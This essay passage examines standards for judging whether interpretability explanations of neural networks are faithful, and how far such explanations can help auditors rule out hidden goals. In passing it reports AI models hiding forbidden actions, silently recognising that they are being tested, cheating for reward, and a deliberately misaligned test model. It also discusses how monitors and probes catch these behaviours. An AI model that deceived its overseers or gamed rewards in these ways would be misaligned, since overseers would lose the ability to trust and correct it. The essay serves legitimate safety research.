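To conclude that a system lacks a goal, we need the same tests and also evidence that the system registered the change. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model might fail to follow the grader only because the documents didn't work. In some of their tasks, the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them. Even with good evidence, the conclusion covers only the outcomes tested. If a mouse ignores every change to the cheese, we can conclude that it isn't seeking cheese, but it may still be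 seeking water.

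## Which properties must carry over for an explanation to be faithful?

A small model can match a system exactly and still leave out what its user needs to know. For example, if a mouse is equally likely to turn left or right, a fair coin correctly describes its turns but doesn't explain them. Researchers therefore have to decide what a model must preserve before they call it faithful. There are five standards for this, and the same small model can meet some and fail others.

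### Control over the named variables

In their work on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues start from the philosopher James Woodward's idea that explaining an event means identifying what made a difference to it, so that we can say what would have happened otherwise and, at least in principle, change it. A small model that matches a network under intervention lets us do this. They therefore hold that a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, possibly after the activations are rewritten in new coordinates. They are inclined to think that this condition is also sufficient.

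In practice, the evidence comes from interchange interventions, and the match is imperfect. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that we should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and approximate abstraction lets us measure that degree.

A theorem shows that if we allow any alignment map, every algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves it. Although this is an obvious objection, Geiger and colleagues suggest that we could take it as good news. They compare it to theorems that let us infer something about an agent's internal structure from its successful behavior. The proof gives a recipe for controlling a network through concepts such as "same shape", changing one variable while leaving the others alone. They admit that the recipe may be too complicated for anyone to carry out, which would make it a poor explanation for people who think causes must be things we can manipulate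 in practice.

They also separate implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. If we care about only one precisely defined behavior, they find it hard to see what we could require beyond a match under intervention. Predicting behavior on new inputs requires more, as they showed with the matching puzzle. One reason to expect success is that people look for compact algorithms, and networks that generalize seem to learn compact solutions too. Geiger and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that when a network begins to generalize, algorithmic structure replaces memorized answers in its hidden layers.

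### Agreement on chosen questions

Xia and Bareinboim define consistency for one question at a time, which suggests a second standard. We list the observations, interventions and counterfactuals that an explanation must get right, and call it faithful if the network and the small model agree on them. Zennaro's review supports this approach. He argues that once we know which properties each definition of abstraction guarantees, we can tailor the definition to the application.

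Lorenz and Tull define an abstraction relative to a stated set of questions, which they call queries. In the network that finds a maximum, the choice of queries affects which descriptions are faithful. If we ask only for outputs on ordinary inputs, "find out which number is larger, then output it" is a faithful description, but interchange interventions rule it out. To tell whether the distance is the sum of Y₁ and Y₂ or the larger of the two, we also have to ask about values set by hand.

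Critics can object that judging an explanation against a chosen set of questions lets people choose the questions it already answers. If the only question is what the network outputs, then a list of its outputs is a faithful explanation. A defender can reply that every standard assumes some set of questions, and that it is better to state them. This is a good reply, but users often don't know in advance what they will need to ask. They also can't assume that an explanation that agrees with the network at one level of Pearl's causal hierarchy will agree with it at higher levels.

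Geiger and colleagues accept part of this standard. They say good explanations depend on the goals, limitations and background knowledge of the people who use them.

### A match for every part

A small model can give correct answers to every question about its own variables even though one of its rules corresponds to nothing in the network. In the earlier adder, two neurons stand for S₁, one computing 2*x* + 2*y* and the other holding an unused copy of *z*. The small model's rule for S₁ uses only *x* and *y*, but no part of the network computes both neurons from *x* and *y* alone, because the second depends on *z*.

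Lorenz and Tull's component-level abstraction excludes this case because each rule in the small model must correspond to a piece of the network that takes the matching inputs and produces the matching outputs. Translating the piece's inputs and then applying the rule must give the same result as running the piece and then translating its output.

They prove that we can check the extra requirement on a constructive abstraction by tracing arrows:

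1. Start from the activations that stand for some high-level variable.
2. Trace the arrows backward, stopping at the activations that stand for its direct causes.
3. Collect everything reached before the stopping points.
4. Repeat this for every other high-level variable.

In a deterministic network, the abstraction passes if no collection contains an activation that stands for a different high-level variable. The description containing S₁ fails because tracing back from the two neurons for S₁ reaches *z*, which is a variable in the small model but not a direct cause of S₁. The distance description of the network that finds a maximum passes. It has no variable for Y₃, but Y₃ becomes part of the rule for the output.

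Under this standard, a missing arrow in the diagram means that the corresponding dependence is absent from the network, so the activations for S₁ don't depend on *z*. Lorenz and Tull also find that they can define these abstractions through mechanisms and input-output behavior, without mentioning interventions. This makes sense because if every part matches separately, replacing one leaves the others matching.

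Lorenz and Tull leave open what the new notion signifies and how many useful abstractions satisfy it, and they don't claim that weaker forms of abstraction are inadequate for explanation. The notion would be hard to use as a standard of faithfulness because neurons in most networks receive at least a little input from every neuron in the previous layer. Tracing the arrows back would reach almost everything, so nearly every sparse description would fail. Ignoring weak connections would require a threshold, and the exact theorem would no longer apply. Networks that Gao and colleagues trained to have mostly zero weights may be better candidates.

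We also still need to restrict alignment maps under this standard. Otherwise, we can recode the adder by letting one new coordinate hold *xy* and using the others to record the whole input. The adder then seems to multiply, and every part matches.

### The same algorithm, whatever it is

The three standards above all require someone to propose a small model. Sun and Toneva point out that for a complex task, such as predicting the next word of ordinary text, it is often unclear how to write one down. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. This lets them compare networks through variants that should share an algorithm, without specifying the algorithm.

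Sun and Toneva also used the method to compare two tasks, labeling words by part of speech and predicting the next word or punctuation mark in ordinary sentences. If GPT-2 relies on grammar to predict the end of a sentence, its activations there should resemble those it uses for labeling. The similarity score was 0.48 for all predictions together, and no different for articles and prepositions. As they expected, it was significantly higher for punctuation that ends a sentence and for closing brackets and quotation marks.

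The comparison between groups is informative, but the scores are hard to interpret on their own. Predictions in general scored 0.48, higher than the 0.43 between different sorting algorithms in the earlier test, although predicting words and labeling them are presumably less alike than two ways of sorting a list.

A more serious objection is that the method needs part of the explanation it is supposed to do without. To make variants, Sun and Toneva have to know which components they can alter without changing the algorithm. For the "Mary and John" task, they got this information from circuits other researchers had found. If such a circuit omitted a dormant backup component, the variants could respond differently to damage and still count as implementing the same algorithm.

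Sun and Toneva describe equivalence as a relaxed version of the interpretation problem. If an explanation of a small network is unfaithful, applying it to a large network because the two have a high similarity score repeats the mistake in the large network.

### Usefulness before completeness

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators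 need to know what led to this behavior.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, which he called "really simple, really boring" but effective.

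On this view, a partial account is good enough if it helps people predict or monitor a network. But a tool can help for the wrong reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a highlighting system that improves its users' decisions even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. A real probe for correct answers to price questions did well until the currency changed. Pragmatists can reply that they should test their tools on new cases, and that a complete account doesn't help if nobody can produce one.

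Some researchers think a complete account is closer than this suggests. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after he updated the architecture without changing the network's size or training data. He also reports that preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B left only about 2–4% of cases not understood. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right and we can learn what each neuron responds to, we would still have to find out how the neurons work together.

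### Five verdicts on two uses

Suppose an engineer wants to repair a network that makes mistakes when adding numbers, and an auditor wants to argue that a language model has no hidden goal. For each standard, the table shows whether a small model that meets it would be enough for the engineer and for the auditor.

| Standard | Repairing an addition error | Ruling out a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
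| match under interchange interventions | enough to find the faulty variable | not enough |
| agreement on chosen questions | enough if the questions cover side effects | enough only for the goals asked about |
| a match for every part | enough if no two rules share neurons | enough if it is exact and covers the whole network |
| equivalent implementations | suggests where a known repair might transfer | not enough |
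| usefulness | enough if the repaired network adds correctly | reduces the risk but doesn't exclude the goal |

### Repairing an addition error

Suppose a network adds two digits by first computing *h* = *x* + *y*, then using *h* to compute the last digit of the answer and a carry. The carry should be 1 when *h* is at least 10, but the network sets it to 1 only when *h* is greater than 10. On 4 + 6, the last digit and the carry are both 0, so the network answers 0.

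An engineer describes this with a small model that has variables for the last digit and the carry. It computes both directly from *x* and *y*, includes the faulty rule, and has no variable for *h*. The model matches the network under every intervention on these two variables. Copying the carry from 7 + 8 into 4 + 6 changes the answer to 10, so the carry is at fault. If the engineer overwrites the carry whenever *x* + *y* = 10, the match guarantees that the repair will work.

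The same small model can mislead the engineer when a permanent repair requires changing the weights. Because the model gives the carry its own rule, the engineer might edit any neuron that the carry depends on, including *h*. Raising *h* by 1 corrects the carry for 4 + 6, but it also changes the last digit to 1, so the network answers 11. The network also now answers 8 for 3 + 4. The right repair is to change the carry's threshold and leave *h* alone.

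Lorenz and Tull's condition for deterministic networks allows this small model. It lets two rules share a neuron that the model omits, because computing *h* twice gives the same result. They also have a stricter condition, for models whose mechanisms may be random, under which the collections for different variables can't overlap. The model fails that condition because *h* is in the collections for both the last digit and the carry. An engineer who plans to edit weights has reason to want the stricter condition even though the network isn't random.

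We reach the same verdict if we choose the right questions. If the engineer asks what happens to the last digit after a change to *h*, the small model can't be used to answer. So the standards give different verdicts on this repair only if we assume that the repair will do nothing but set the variables named in the model.

A similarity score would be less useful. It could easily count a network with the faulty threshold as equivalent to a correct one, because the two differ only when the digits add up to 10. A pragmatist would try the repair on all 100 pairs of digits and keep it if the answers were right. Nobody can test every question that a language model might get, but a wrong sum is easy to recognize, so an incomplete explanation is a small risk.

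### Ruling out a hidden goal

A hidden goal may produce no visible mistakes until the model has an opportunity to act on it. The auditor also has to rule out such a goal, and a successful swap only shows that something is present. Even if the named variables score perfectly, the network could still represent a goal elsewhere or have one that affects its behavior only on rare inputs.

It helps to ask, as with the mouse, how the behavior would change if the model's actions had different consequences. Højmark and colleagues did this by reversing what a grader and its users preferred. But this approach covers only the goals that someone has thought to ask about.

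A high-level description would account for every influence on the model's behavior if it matched the network exactly in every part, included everything that affects the output, and distinguished harmful outputs from harmless ones. No one has such a description of a large language model.

This standard can also disagree with the first one about information that a network holds but doesn't use. Suppose a small model has one variable for the user's request and another for signs that the prompt is a test, and it computes the network's plan from the request alone. In the network, the neurons for the plan also record the signs of a test, but nothing later uses that record. The small model passes every interchange intervention but fails the part-by-part standard. The record is harmless if the network will never change, but if its developers plan further training, later layers could learn to use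 it, so the auditor would want to know about it.

Testing for equivalence requires a second network that is known to lack the goal, which is the kind of fact the auditor was trying to establish. The method also treats components as irrelevant if altering them doesn't affect behavior on the chosen task. These could include a component that matters only in a rare situation, so the test might count a network with a hidden goal as equivalent to one without it.

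Current audits mostly follow the pragmatic approach. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda lists among his influences Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that puts such recognition into words. One copy of a language model describes an activation in text, another reconstructs the activation from that text, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

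The researchers also tested the tool on a model that had been trained to be misaligned. AI agents that investigated this model did better with the tool than without it, which is relevant evidence because the right answer was known. However, the tool's training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a text could help reconstruct an activation without describing what the network does with it. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods.

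Simpler monitors can also work. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating for reward, and that probes can detect the cheating as it happens. Atticus Geiger, a coauthor, holds a demanding view of what it takes to implement an algorithm, so that view is compatible with using probes for monitoring.

An auditor who relies on tools like these can argue that they would probably have detected a goal like those in the test models. To extend this argument to hidden goals in general, the auditor must assume that goals that arise by accident in training leave traces similar to those left by goals that researchers put there on purpose.
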